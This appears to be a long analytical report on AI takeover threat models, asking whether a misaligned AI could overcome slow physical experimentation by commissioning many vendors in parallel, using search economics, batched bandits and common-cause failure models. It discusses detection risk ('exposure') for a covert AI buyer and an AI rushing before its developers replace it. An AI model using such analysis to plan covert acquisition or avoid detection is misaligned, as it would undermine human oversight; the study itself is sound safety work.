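# Could a misaligned AI beat slow physical work by hiring many vendors at once?

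## The argument from slow physical work, and the reply that many vendors can try at once

An AI takeover is a scenario in which an artificial intelligence gains lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. Writers on the subject usually assume that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. They disagree about how a takeover would unfold, and especially about how fast. An AI can calculate and send messages very quickly, but until robots can do general physical work, it needs people to build machines or make new materials. An AI that needed new equipment would have to hire a workshop, a laboratory or someone with a garage.

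Some people doubt a fast takeover because physical work often fails, depends on practised skill, and improves over trials that take days or weeks each. Others answer that a capable and patient AI could order fifty versions of the same job from fifty firms and learn from all of them in the time a human team takes to learn from one. In this report, parallel commissioning means ordering several variants of the same piece of physical work from different vendors at the same time. A vendor is any independent firm, laboratory or person paid to do physical work.

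### Why hired hands are slow

Suppose an AI needs a coating that keeps the steel body of a garden pump from rusting. It sends a recipe and instructions to a paint shop. The shop buys the ingredients, cleans the steel, sprays it, bakes it, runs the pump in salt water for ten days and reports that the coating blistered along one edge. The AI changes the recipe and orders again. Each cycle of ordering, making, testing and reading the result is a round, and each variant that a vendor makes and tests is an attempt. The total wait is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. If a round lasts three weeks, it hardly matters whether the AI spends an hour or a millisecond on the next recipe.

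People who expect fast AI progress accept that the slow steps in a task limit how much speeding up the rest can help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A page of the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the whole trip gets only two and a half times faster. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, goes further on his blog, The Technium, where he calls the belief that intelligence alone solves problems "thinkism". His examples include the ageing of cells and nuclear fusion, which he thinks no mind could work out just by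 reading and thinking about published research.

One problem is that written instructions do not convey tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice. An experienced sprayer judges from the sheen of the wet film whether the coat is too thick, and probably could not write down how. The shop may therefore spoil a good recipe, and its report may then list poor adhesion without showing whether the recipe or the spraying caused it. To find out, the AI has to order the same recipe again, preferably from a different shop.

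Reed (2026) makes a similar but broader argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, by which he means arduous contact with the real world "in serial time". For most tasks, he says, the text used to train AI models contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps involved, and learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. Reed's essay contains no measurements (he warns readers to expect "bombastic claims"), and he is writing about an AI that improves itself inside a data centre, cut off from the economy. An AI that hires vendors is better placed, because it can use the sprayer's skill without having to acquire it, and every report it reads adds to the records that Reed finds missing. But it can't hire skill that nobody has yet, and much of the skill needed for a really new material or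 machine will be of that kind.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the coating depends on four choices (cleaning method, primer, recipe, baking temperature) with five options for each, and a test can show whether each choice was right before the shop makes the next. A buyer who tries one option at a time may need twenty rounds, while a buyer with five vendors can try all five options at each stage and needs only four. At three weeks a round, that cuts the time from sixty weeks to twelve. The buyer could also skip the stages and order every combination at once. That would take a single round but 5⁴ = 625 attempts, which is extravagant but possible, as long as the buyer can list all the options beforehand.

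A misaligned AI often can't beat slow physical work by hiring many vendors at once, because what to try next may depend on earlier results. If a blister reveals that salt creeps under the primer at a weld, the useful options for the next stage may be ones that nobody would have listed before seeing it. Serial depth is the smallest number of rounds a task needs when each step depends on the result of the one before, and hiring more vendors can't reduce it.

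Yudkowsky (2013), the writer most closely associated with the fast scenario, gives one of the clearer accounts of this limit in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He describes time, as an economic resource, as the ability of events to happen one after another, and suggests "serial causal depth" as a more descriptive name. Nobody could invent the transistor, for example, until somebody had discovered electricity. He also gives the example of the chip maker Intel, which then spent about 17% of its sales on research. Intel could, with some difficulty, have doubled its research staff to try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Because it did not, he infers that the company expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones. If they had all been one step away, in what he calls a flat search space, twice as many researchers would have reached them in half the time. This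 inference is loose because, as Carl Shulman noted in a comment on a draft, Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries from outside the company.

Yudkowsky then asks whether slow instruments and slow manual work would hold back a fast thinker. They would in particle physics and astronomy, where scientists schedule every minute of machine time. But most laboratories close at night, and he takes this as a sign that researchers' brains, which need sleep, limit the work more than the equipment does. The sign is ambiguous for an AI that relies on vendors, because the AI replaces the person who chooses the next experiment but still depends on technicians, who also need sleep, to set it up.

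### The reply in its strongest form

The reply accepts that rounds are slow and denies that a capable AI would need many of them. It rests on four premises.

1. Variants are cheap to write. Once an AI can produce one sensible design with instructions, the hundredth costs it only a little more computing.
2. Vendors work independently. A faulty oven in one shop does nothing to the samples in another, and one sprayer's bad habits stay with that sprayer.
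3. One success is enough. The buyer needs a single working coating, can recognise it when it arrives, and loses only the price of the others.
4. Patience and money suffice. The AI can wait out the rounds it does need and pay for every attempt, and nothing else stands in its way.

If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, and *n* attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ordering sixty different recipes together, each with a 5% chance, gives about a 95% chance of at least one success in a single round. A human team that tried one such recipe per round would need twenty rounds on average to get a success. The failures are useful too, since sixty reports will usually contain more information than one.

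The scenario that started much of this argument used vendors but did not depend on having many. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that works out how to design proteins, e-mails orders to commercial laboratories, finds a person to carry out a last manual step, and uses the crude product to make better tools. Some laboratories already advertised a 72-hour turnaround. The scenario is fast because each round is short and because it assumes the AI could get the design nearly right by thought alone, before anybody made anything.

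A 2013 footnote by Yudkowsky comes closer to the idea of hiring many vendors at once. He writes that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by an AI, might look very fast to a human and yet consist of "a long serial depth of parallel efforts, most of which fail". The AI would learn from the failures, change its strategy and wait for the results of distant experiments. On his account, the AI goes through many rounds, and it gets through them quickly if each round is short and includes many attempts. He also allows that better sensors and manipulators take longer to build than better algorithms take to write, and that this delay could slow the whole process.

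The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* lists more ways to save time on experiments. An AI can analyze the data it already has more carefully, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can also run enough fast, less reliable tests in parallel to match the reliability of one slow test. For the pump, that might mean replacing the ten-day salt bath with a hotter one-day bath in thirty different shops. This works well against random error, such as an occasional badly cleaned sample, but does nothing against bias. If heat makes a bad coating look good, it will do so in all thirty shops.

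The most ambitious item on the list is to build one complicated device that functions whichever of the ten best guesses about how the world works is true, and to skip the tests entirely. Unlike parallel commissioning, this covers ten possibilities in a single attempt, though a buyer could combine the two. The supplement gives as a precedent the satellites of the Global Positioning System, which engineers programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not. Those engineers had only two candidate answers and knew both. A device that allows for ten guesses fails if all ten are wrong, and a coating that must resist ten suspected causes of rust may be harder to make than any coating that resists one.

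The supplement also cites the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion, but which finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping happened in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment. This supports the claim that clever people find and remove bottlenecks. It is weaker evidence that a project can do without rounds, because the improved methods arrived after a decade of work.

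### The dispute over 10,000 attempts

A 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, directly challenges the reply. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* disputes Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario, which ends with a nanobot, a hypothetical microscopic machine that copies itself. The post grants that an experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have studied every chip on the board and each behaves predictably when used as specified. No such stock of well-understood parts exists for a new kind of molecular machine. According to the post, the AI could not solve this by calculation, because nobody can simulate large physical systems exactly and the usual approximations rely on experiments. The AI would need good laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports on how each prototype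 failed. The post concludes only that people who wanted to delay the project could probably do so by years, not that the project is impossible.

One commenter objected that the same style of reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Sceptics in 2008 had thought that problem too hard even for a superintelligence. This is a fair objection to confident pessimism, but AlphaFold learned from a database of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so the fast computation came after a great deal of slow physical work. The post's author argued separately that knowing a protein's shape does not settle what the protein does.

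Another commenter defended something very like parallel commissioning. The commenter argued that engineers succeed with incomplete knowledge by adding safety margins, and that an AI's plan could contain many designs, most of which need not work. The author answered that engineers had found their reliable designs, including the transistor, through a lot of experiment. The author wrote that even 10,000 parallel attempts would fail "because I don't think the data itself is out there". Physicists, in the author's example, needed accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies, and random noise from other measurements would have taught them nothing about it. The commenter thought the author was tying the chance that a single plan works too closely to the chance that one of several parallel plans works, since the AI "only needs to find one approach that works".

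In terms of the formula, the two disagree about *p* and about whether the attempts are independent. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If each has a one in a million chance, it is 1%. So knowing that there are 10,000 attempts isn't enough without an estimate of *p*. The attempts may well also succeed or fail together. If every design rests on the same wrong guess about how the molecules behave, the result is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many attempts fail, and 10,000 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. The author in effect treats this as the normal case for really new machinery, while the commenter supposes that a good enough designer can base different designs on different guesses. Neither gives any figures.

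The two positions may be closer than they sound. The author says the AI needs a feedback loop, and 10,000 failed attempts would produce up to 10,000 reports, which the AI could use to plan a second batch. The objection is therefore strong if the AI must succeed in one round, but much weaker if it has five. The commenter was unsure about one round. They would not have chosen to bet either way at even odds on an AI building nanobots without prior experiments, though they leaned towards yes if forced. They also insisted that an AI might need experiments without needing "lots of serial time", since a plan can include experiments.

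### What the evidence has to settle

The number of rounds that parallel commissioning would save depends on the serial depth of the task, which hardly anybody has tried to estimate for the technologies that matter most in takeover scenarios. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that writers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become and very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. The group could think of only one public analysis that designs a specific technology under explicit assumptions about future AI, Damon Binder's work on energy production. It proposes that researchers define a technology concretely, fix the number, speed and physical tools of the AIs, and then estimate the time required. Without such estimates, researchers can draw on general models of search,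 such as the economist Philip Trammell's model of parallelizability, and on the record of people who have tried many things at once.

The benefit of hiring many vendors depends on how independent their failures are. If sixty vendors get bad primer from the same supplier, the buyer has made fewer than sixty independent attempts. The effective number of attempts is how many fully independent attempts would give the same chance of success as the correlated ones the buyer made. It is plausible that the vendors' ovens and sprayers fail independently, but much less plausible that the designs do, since one AI wrote them all.

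Exposure is the chance that somebody notices the buyer's activity and acts on it. It grows with every extra vendor, because more people read the orders and may wonder about them. Using many vendors makes it likely that at least one will succeed, but for the same reason it makes it likely that at least one will become suspicious. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* adds that exposure is worse for a buyer developing a new kind of machine, because experiments on unrelated things teach little about it and the informative orders therefore have to resemble what the buyer is really after.

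Hiring many vendors at once takes money, as well as labour to write orders, chase deliveries and compare reports that different people wrote in different ways. At an invented price of $2,000 an attempt, the staged search for the pump coating costs at most $40,000 and takes twelve weeks. Ordering all 625 combinations at once takes three weeks but costs $1.25 million.

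## Models of search: how much time parallel attempts can save

Since the 1950s, economists and statisticians have compared trying options at the same time with trying them one by one, mostly for air forces, manufacturers and hospitals. Their models show how many rounds a buyer can save by ordering many attempts at once, and what each saved round costs. Both depend on how much the buyer learns from a failed attempt and whether the buyer can list the options in advance.

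### Prototypes of a fighter aircraft

Nelson (1959), an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that the Air Force should pay for competing designs side by side when it wanted a large technical advance, nobody could say which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Two years later Nelson published a worked example, which Scherer (2011) retells and corrects in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

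An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. The test flights show whether the design is good or poor, and each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force finishes only one design, and picks a good one if it has any.

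With one prototype, the expected cost (the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances) is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes at once, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The air force spends an extra $10 million at the start and expects to save $12 million later, so two prototypes are cheaper on average than one, as well as faster.

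Scherer noticed that Nelson had compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype. The air force could also build one, look at the result, and start another only if the first was poor. If it builds up to three prototypes this way, the expected cost is lower than under any parallel plan, but the wait is longer.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
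| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building three at once instead of one after another costs $10.4 million more and saves about 19 months. That is worthwhile if the air force values each month saved at more than about $540,000. Nelson assumed a value of $1 million a month, which makes building three at once the best plan in the table.

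Even an unlimited number of prototypes could not bring the time below 40 months, because a good design still takes 20 months to build and 20 to finish. Parallel attempts shorten only the search for that design, so they can save less than a third of the 58 months needed with one prototype.

Scherer also worked out a case with much longer odds, closer to the search for a new drug. Each trial has a 1% chance of success, costs $1,000 and takes a year. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, and the firm discounts future money at 6% a year. Scherer fixed the number of rounds and looked for the most profitable number of trials in each round.

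| Rounds allowed | Trials per round | Most trials in all | Chance of success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years |
| 2 | 87 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| 3 | 74 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| 4 | 66 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 years |

Allowing a second round raises profit substantially, but allowing a third or fourth changes it little. In this model, the firm learns nothing from a failed trial except that it failed. The second round helps because the firm pays for it only if the first fails, so it can afford to plan more trials in total. A buyer of physical work could therefore get most of the benefit of making attempts in sequence with only two rounds.

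The same trade-off applies to the garden pump's sixty coating recipes. Each has a 5% chance of working, so trying them all in one round gives about a 95% chance of success. In 1966, Scherer calculated that the cheapest way to reach that chance in up to six rounds was to order 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 attempts, which also adds up to sixty. A buyer who followed this schedule and stopped at the first success would pay for about 23 attempts and wait about 2.9 rounds on average. Ordering all sixty at once saves roughly two rounds but means paying for about 37 more attempts on average.

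These figures treat every success as equally good. Often one coating lasts two years and another twenty, so a buyer may want to keep looking after the first success. Scherer compared research to throwing darts at random at a board of 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. The average payoff was about $7,000, and when a throw cost $4,000 or less, adding throws remained worthwhile up to 100, the most he tried. Of every 100 throws, about 36 hit a payoff that an earlier throw had claimed. A single buyer who writes all the orders could avoid much of this duplication, unlike rival firms working in secret.

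Having a single buyer also has a drawback, because Scherer's calculations require independent trials. He warns that an organisation running all the trials, as the AI would, may favour certain broad technical approaches, which lowers the return.

### How many batches to order

Scherer took the number of rounds as given. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) models how many rounds a designer should plan when the list of designs is fixed. Exactly one of *N* designs is right, and the designer has some idea of how likely each is. A test costs *c* and shows for certain whether a design is the right one. Each round also costs c_τ in delay, however many tests it includes. The designer tries to minimize the expected total cost of tests and delay.

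The best plan is to rank the designs from most to least likely and cut the list into *n* batches, where

n = the integer part of 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/c_τ),

except that *n* can't be less than 1 or more than *N*. Batch number *i* should have a total probability of 2(n − i) / (n(n − 1)) of containing the right design. For the last batch, where i = n, this comes to zero. The last batch is therefore empty, and the designer really orders n − 1 batches. (If n = 1, everything goes into one batch.)

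Suppose a buyer has 100 equally likely coatings for the pump, a test costs $10,000, and each round of delay costs $100,000. Then 2cN/c_τ is 20, the square root of 20.25 is 4.5, and *n* is 5. The four real batches have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the buyer orders 40 coatings, then 30, then 20, then 10, and stops when one works. The expected number of rounds is

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.

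A buyer who tested one coating at a time would need 50.5 rounds on average. Testing in batches requires more tests, an average of 65 rather than 50.5, because the buyer commits to a whole batch before seeing any of its results. But the expected total cost is $850,000 with batches, compared with about $5.6 million for testing one at a time and $1.1 million for testing all 100 at once.

This result strongly supports parallel commissioning, which takes 25 times fewer rounds for 29% more tests. The exact number of batches isn't critical. If the buyer had to finish in two rounds, the best plan would be to test 55 coatings and then 45, at an expected cost of $897,500, only 6% above the minimum. This agrees with what Scherer found by a different method.

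The cost of delay matters much more. If each round of delay costs at least $1 million, the cost of testing all 100 coatings, the buyer should order them all at once. If it costs only $1,000, the formula gives n = 45 and about 15 expected rounds. Below about $200, the buyer should test one coating at a time.

That is a problem for the reply, in which the AI is both patient and quick to hire many vendors. A patient buyer loses little by waiting, so it saves money by ordering a few attempts at a time over many rounds. The AI has a reason to pay for hundreds of simultaneous attempts only if it would lose a lot by waiting, perhaps because it expects its developers to replace it soon.

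Cheaper tests, by contrast, favor running more of them in parallel. Loch and colleagues give the example of drug companies, where chemists used to make and test five or ten compounds at a time. New methods cut the cost of a test by orders of magnitude, and firms moved to batches of hundreds or thousands. In the car industry, computer simulation cut both the cost of a test and the wait for its result, which fell almost to zero. When the wait shrinks faster than the cost, the best plan may be to run many quick rounds and learn from each. An AI that found a way to get results in an hour would have less reason to hire many vendors at once.

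#### Tests that can be wrong

Real tests sometimes give wrong results, more often when the vendor lacks practice. Loch and colleagues measure a test's quality by its fidelity, *f*, which runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). A right design passes with probability (1 + f)/2 and a wrong one with probability (1 − f)/2. They prove that the lower the fidelity, the more designs the buyer should test at once. A round of unreliable tests narrows the list less, so a buyer who tests only a few designs at a time would need even more rounds, each with its delay.

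Noise in the tests makes parallel attempts more attractive relative to single ones, but it doesn't make the task quicker. With a fidelity of 0.8, a right design passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%. If the buyer thought a coating had a 1% chance of being the right one, a pass would raise that to only about 8%. Testing all 100 coatings at once would produce around ten false passes, and the buyer would need another round of tests to sort them out.

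A buyer with many vendors could also send each recipe to five shops and accept the majority verdict. The theorem leaves out this option because it covers only tests of different designs. If the five shops erred independently, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time, and the 100 coatings would produce about one false pass instead of ten. This would take 500 tests and couldn't correct an error that all five shops share.

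#### When failures point the way

In this model, a failed test rules out one design, and the designer learns nothing else from it. Loch and colleagues say that how much a designer can learn depends on the "solution landscape", their term for how performance varies from one design to the next. If every design except one is equally bad, a failure gives no clue about which design to try next. If performance rises smoothly towards a single peak, each result shows how to improve the design, and a designer who tests one at a time may reach the peak after only a few trials.

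Extra vendors save less time when each failure shows which direction to try next. Suppose a buyer is searching 1,000 settings for the right baking temperature, and each failed sample shows whether the oven was too hot or too cool. With one vendor, the buyer can halve the range with each test and finish in about ten rounds. With nine vendors, the buyer can divide the range into ten parts each round and finish in three, so nine times as many vendors make the search only about three times as fast. If failed samples showed nothing about direction, nine vendors would cut the number of rounds by a factor of about nine.

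Parallel attempts thus save the most time in models where the buyer learns the least from each failure. A buyer that doesn't know which options are likely to work gains the most from hiring many vendors, but it also has the most options to test. The better the buyer understands the problem, the fewer rounds of attempts it needs, and the fewer it can eliminate by hiring more vendors.

### Batched bandits

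So far the buyer has been looking for one thing that works. Often several things work some of the time, and the buyer must find out which works best while using them. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A player has *T* pulls to divide among several machines, or arms, whose random payouts have different averages. The player's regret is how much more the best arm would have paid on average over *T* pulls than the player's choices did. Trying every arm often enough to compare them wastes pulls on bad ones, but settling too early risks sticking with the wrong arm.

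In the usual bandit problem, the player sees the result of each pull before making the next. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) studies the case where results arrive only at the end of each batch. Its motivating example is clinical trials, in which doctors treat a group of patients at the same time and use the results to design the next trial. Each batch is a round, and each pull is something like an attempt.

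For two treatments, they propose a simple policy called explore-then-commit. The doctors give each treatment to half the patients in a batch and then check whether one is clearly better. If so, every later patient gets it. If neither is clearly better by the start of the last batch, all the remaining patients get the one with the higher average so far. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the idea to any number of treatments. After each batch, the doctors drop the treatments that look clearly worse and divide the next batch equally among the rest.

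Both groups first consider the worst case, in which the arms differ by whatever amount causes the most regret. A player who sees every result as it comes can keep this worst-case regret to around √T. With *M* batches, the regret is around T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million pulls, leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, that gives:

| Batches | Regret after a million pulls |
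|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | about 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 (every result seen at once) | 1,000 |

Moving from one batch to two makes a very large difference, and with five batches the player does nearly as well as someone who reads a million results separately. Each extra batch roughly halves the gap between the exponent and its ideal value of 1/2. The number of batches needed therefore grows only like log log *T*, where *T* is the number of pulls. Using natural logarithms, log log *T* is less than 3 for a million pulls and slightly more than 3 for a billion.

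Few batches are enough because each can be much longer than the last without adding much regret. After *t* pulls, the player can detect differences between arms down to about 1/√t. Any arms that survive are closer together than that, so each pull of the wrong one in the next batch adds little regret. With three batches and a million pulls, the first ends after about 2,700 pulls, the second after about 139,000, and the third runs to the end.

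The worst case is an easy standard to meet, though. If one arm is far better than the others, a player who sees each result as it comes in will notice early and have much less regret than √T. A player who works in batches needs more of them to match this on every problem than to match it only on the hardest one. The batched player wants to stop exploring as soon as the difference shows, but doesn't know when that will be and may have to wait for the end of a batch that is far too long.

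The remedy is to end each batch at a fixed multiple of the point where the previous one ended. For a million pulls, the multiple is ten with six batches and two with twenty, so the player may explore for up to ten times or twice as long as necessary, respectively. The number of batches needed to keep this waste small grows like log T. Statisticians call this result instance-dependent or problem-dependent, because the regret depends on how far apart the arms' true average payoffs are.

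Gao and colleagues also prove that no policy could manage with many fewer batches. Letting the player choose the size of each batch after seeing the earlier results barely helps, so a buyer could apparently fix the schedule of orders in advance and lose almost nothing.

These theorems describe how regret grows over a very large number of pulls, and the constants they leave out may matter to a buyer who can afford 300 attempts. They also count what the player loses along the way, which makes sense when the pulls are treatments given to patients, but less sense for a buyer who would accept 299 failures to get one working device. The most serious limit is that the player has a fixed set of arms, all available from the start. The player learns nothing about the other arms by pulling one, and never discovers a new one. This suits a buyer who already has a good coating and wants to know which of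 ten paint shops applies it most reliably, but not one who still has to invent the coating.

### Six steps in one round

In all these models, the right answer is already on the list. Nelson's air force always ends up with an aircraft, even if it is an expensive one. In the model of Loch and colleagues, the candidates' probabilities of being right add up to 100%. If there is a 30% chance that none of the 100 coatings works, the buyer can order all of them and still fail 30% of the time, and will then need a new idea.

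Even a complete list may be too long to order. The pump coating, with four choices of five options each, needed 625 attempts to finish in one round. Suppose instead that a task has six steps with ten options each, and the buyer can test a step only after solving the one before it. Ten vendors can work through it stage by stage in six rounds and 60 attempts. Two steps guessed together have 10 × 10 = 100 combinations, three have 1,000, and all six have a million. At the three weeks a round and $2,000 an attempt already assumed for the pump coating, the choices are these:

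| Rounds | Steps guessed together | Attempts | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 60 | 18 weeks | $120,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 300 | 9 weeks | $600,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 2,000 | 6 weeks | $4 million |
| 1 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 3 weeks | $2 billion |

Saving the first nine weeks costs an extra $480,000, which a well-funded buyer might pay, but saving the last three costs almost $2 billion. The buyer would also struggle to find workshops able to make a million samples in three weeks.

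Better judgement changes the figures in the table more than extra money does. If an AI could rule out eight of the ten options at each step without testing, it would have 2⁶ = 64 combinations left and could order them all in one round for $128,000. But this works only if the correct option is among the two it keeps at all six steps. If that happens 90% of the time at each step, the chance that one of the 64 attempts works is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so an AI in this position may well prefer two or three rounds to one.

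The buyer may also find a way to test the steps separately. Loch and colleagues borrow the economist Herbert Simon's example of a thief trying to open a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If the thief can only check whether the door opens, there are 100¹⁰ combinations to search. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials separately and needs about 500 tries on average. In the six-step task, a separate test for each step would likewise show when that step was right. If the tests didn't depend on one another, the buyer could order all 60 attempts in one round.

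Engineers call a product modular when they can design and test its parts separately. Loch and colleagues prove that modular products are the cheapest to test. When every part affects every other, the expected cost of testing grows exponentially with the number of parts. They also warn that the designer loses most of the benefit of modularity if even one function depends on all the parts. This warning applies to the pump. A shop can check whether a primer sticks to bare steel without knowing the top coat, but whether the finished pump rusts at a weld may depend on the cleaning, the primer, the recipe and the oven together.

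### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Philip Trammell's model of parallelizability applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. In July, Trammell (2026) argued in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the number of researchers can't always speed up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Economists who model automated research usually assume that it does. A technological singularity means growth in technology that keeps accelerating without limit.

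Trammell asks readers to imagine a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join, the team won't succeed within ten minutes. It must find possible improvements, install them and test them, and it will probably have to repeat these steps several times. This is an example of serial depth, which he regards as one of two limits on useful parallel research.

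The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers help only if they can make plans that don't duplicate one another, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Trammell expects machines to be better at this than people, because new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share records. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines could greatly increase the number who can usefully work together, but that the number would still be finite.

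He uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets people or machines divide research and combine the results. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. In the six-step task, for example, a buyer of physical work needs only ten vendors to test all ten options at a step. Additional vendors can do little more than repeat those tests or guess at the next step.

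Better tools raise the limit on how much time parallel attempts can save. Trammell's example is an accurate simulator of the factory's production line, which would let engineers test many changes side by side without stopping the line. An AI that built a good simulator of its coating could explore later steps before the vendors had finished the earlier ones. But an accurate simulator, like AlphaFold, depends on existing measurements.

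Once AI has automated research, the long-run outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology raises the ceiling. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion in technology hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier, the explosion comes later and builds more gradually. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

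Trammell doesn't say which of these is most likely. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them in parallel, and he expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly in any case. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example by choosing better experiments. His argument is mainly about AI systems that do AI research, where much of the work is computation. Serial depth probably matters more when every round requires oven time and a delivery, but his model doesn't measure how much more.

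Other economists are more confident of explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several connected sectors, where progress in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth becomes explosive within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. Even if this is true of a whole economy over six years, it may not do much to shorten a buyer's wait for a salt bath, since automating a task doesn't by itself allow its steps to happen all at once.

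Researchers could in principle measure this ceiling. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination tools move that point. For physical work, they could give the same coating problem to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand workshops, and count the rounds of trials each group needs to solve it.

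## Models of risk: shared failures, exposure and cost as vendors are added

Most of the calculations so far assume that attempts fail independently, and none allows for a vendor who reports the buyer. The model below includes both shared failures and reporting. It is this reference's own illustration and uses invented numbers, so it can show how the risks interact but not how large they are.

Twenty workshops coat a steel pump body for a buyer, each using a different variant of the recipe. Each attempt has a 10% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%.

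Now suppose the AI based all twenty variants on one belief about why the steel rusts, and there is a 60% chance the belief is wrong. If it is wrong, every attempt fails, and if it is right, each attempt independently has a 25% chance of working. Each attempt still has a 10% chance of working overall (0.4 × 0.25), but the chance of at least one success in twenty is 0.4 × (1 − 0.75²⁰), or about 40%.

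In both cases, the buyer gets an average of two working coatings out of twenty. But with the shared belief, it gets none about 60% of the time and around five otherwise. Hiring more workshops barely helps, since five attempts give a 31% chance of success, ten give 38%, and no number can give more than 40%.

A second round helps much more. After twenty failures, the chance that the belief was wrong rises from 60% to 99.8%, so the AI can drop that belief and try another. If the next belief has the same odds, a second round of twenty brings the total chance of success to 64%. These results give some support to both sides in the dispute over 10,000 attempts at a nanobot.

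### What twenty attempts are worth

Statisticians have a standard formula for the effective number of attempts when the buyer wants an average. If every pair of results has the same correlation ρ (a measure that is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for results that always match), the average of *n* results is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

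In the pump example, two particular attempts both work 0.4 × 0.25² = 2.5% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. Dividing the difference, 1.5%, by 0.1 × 0.9 gives a correlation of one sixth. Twenty attempts are therefore worth 4.8 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth six.

This calculation is right for a buyer who has twenty shops measure how well one paint sticks and averages the readings. It is only a guide for a buyer who needs at least one success. It happens to work well here, since 4.8 independent attempts at 10% each would give about a 40% chance. But suppose that one time in six, a shared accident makes all twenty jobs turn out the same, with a 10% chance that they all succeed and a 90% chance that they all fail, and that otherwise the jobs are independent. Each attempt still has a 10% chance and the correlation is still one sixth, but the chance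 of at least one success is 75%, about the same as with 13 independent attempts. The results differ because the buyer fails only when all twenty attempts fail, and the correlation between pairs of attempts doesn't determine how often that happens.

### Where shared failures come from

Engineers who design safety equipment have worried about shared failures for fifty years, because a second alarm adds little protection if one fault can silence both. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, such as an error in the specification. The coupling factor is the shared feature that lets the fault reach every item, such as the same design, procedures, staff or location.

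For a buyer with many vendors, shared faults can enter at four layers.

The AI's design is the most widely shared source of failure. If the AI is wrong about rust, the error affects what every workshop makes, however carefully each one works, and nobody in the workshops is likely to spot it.

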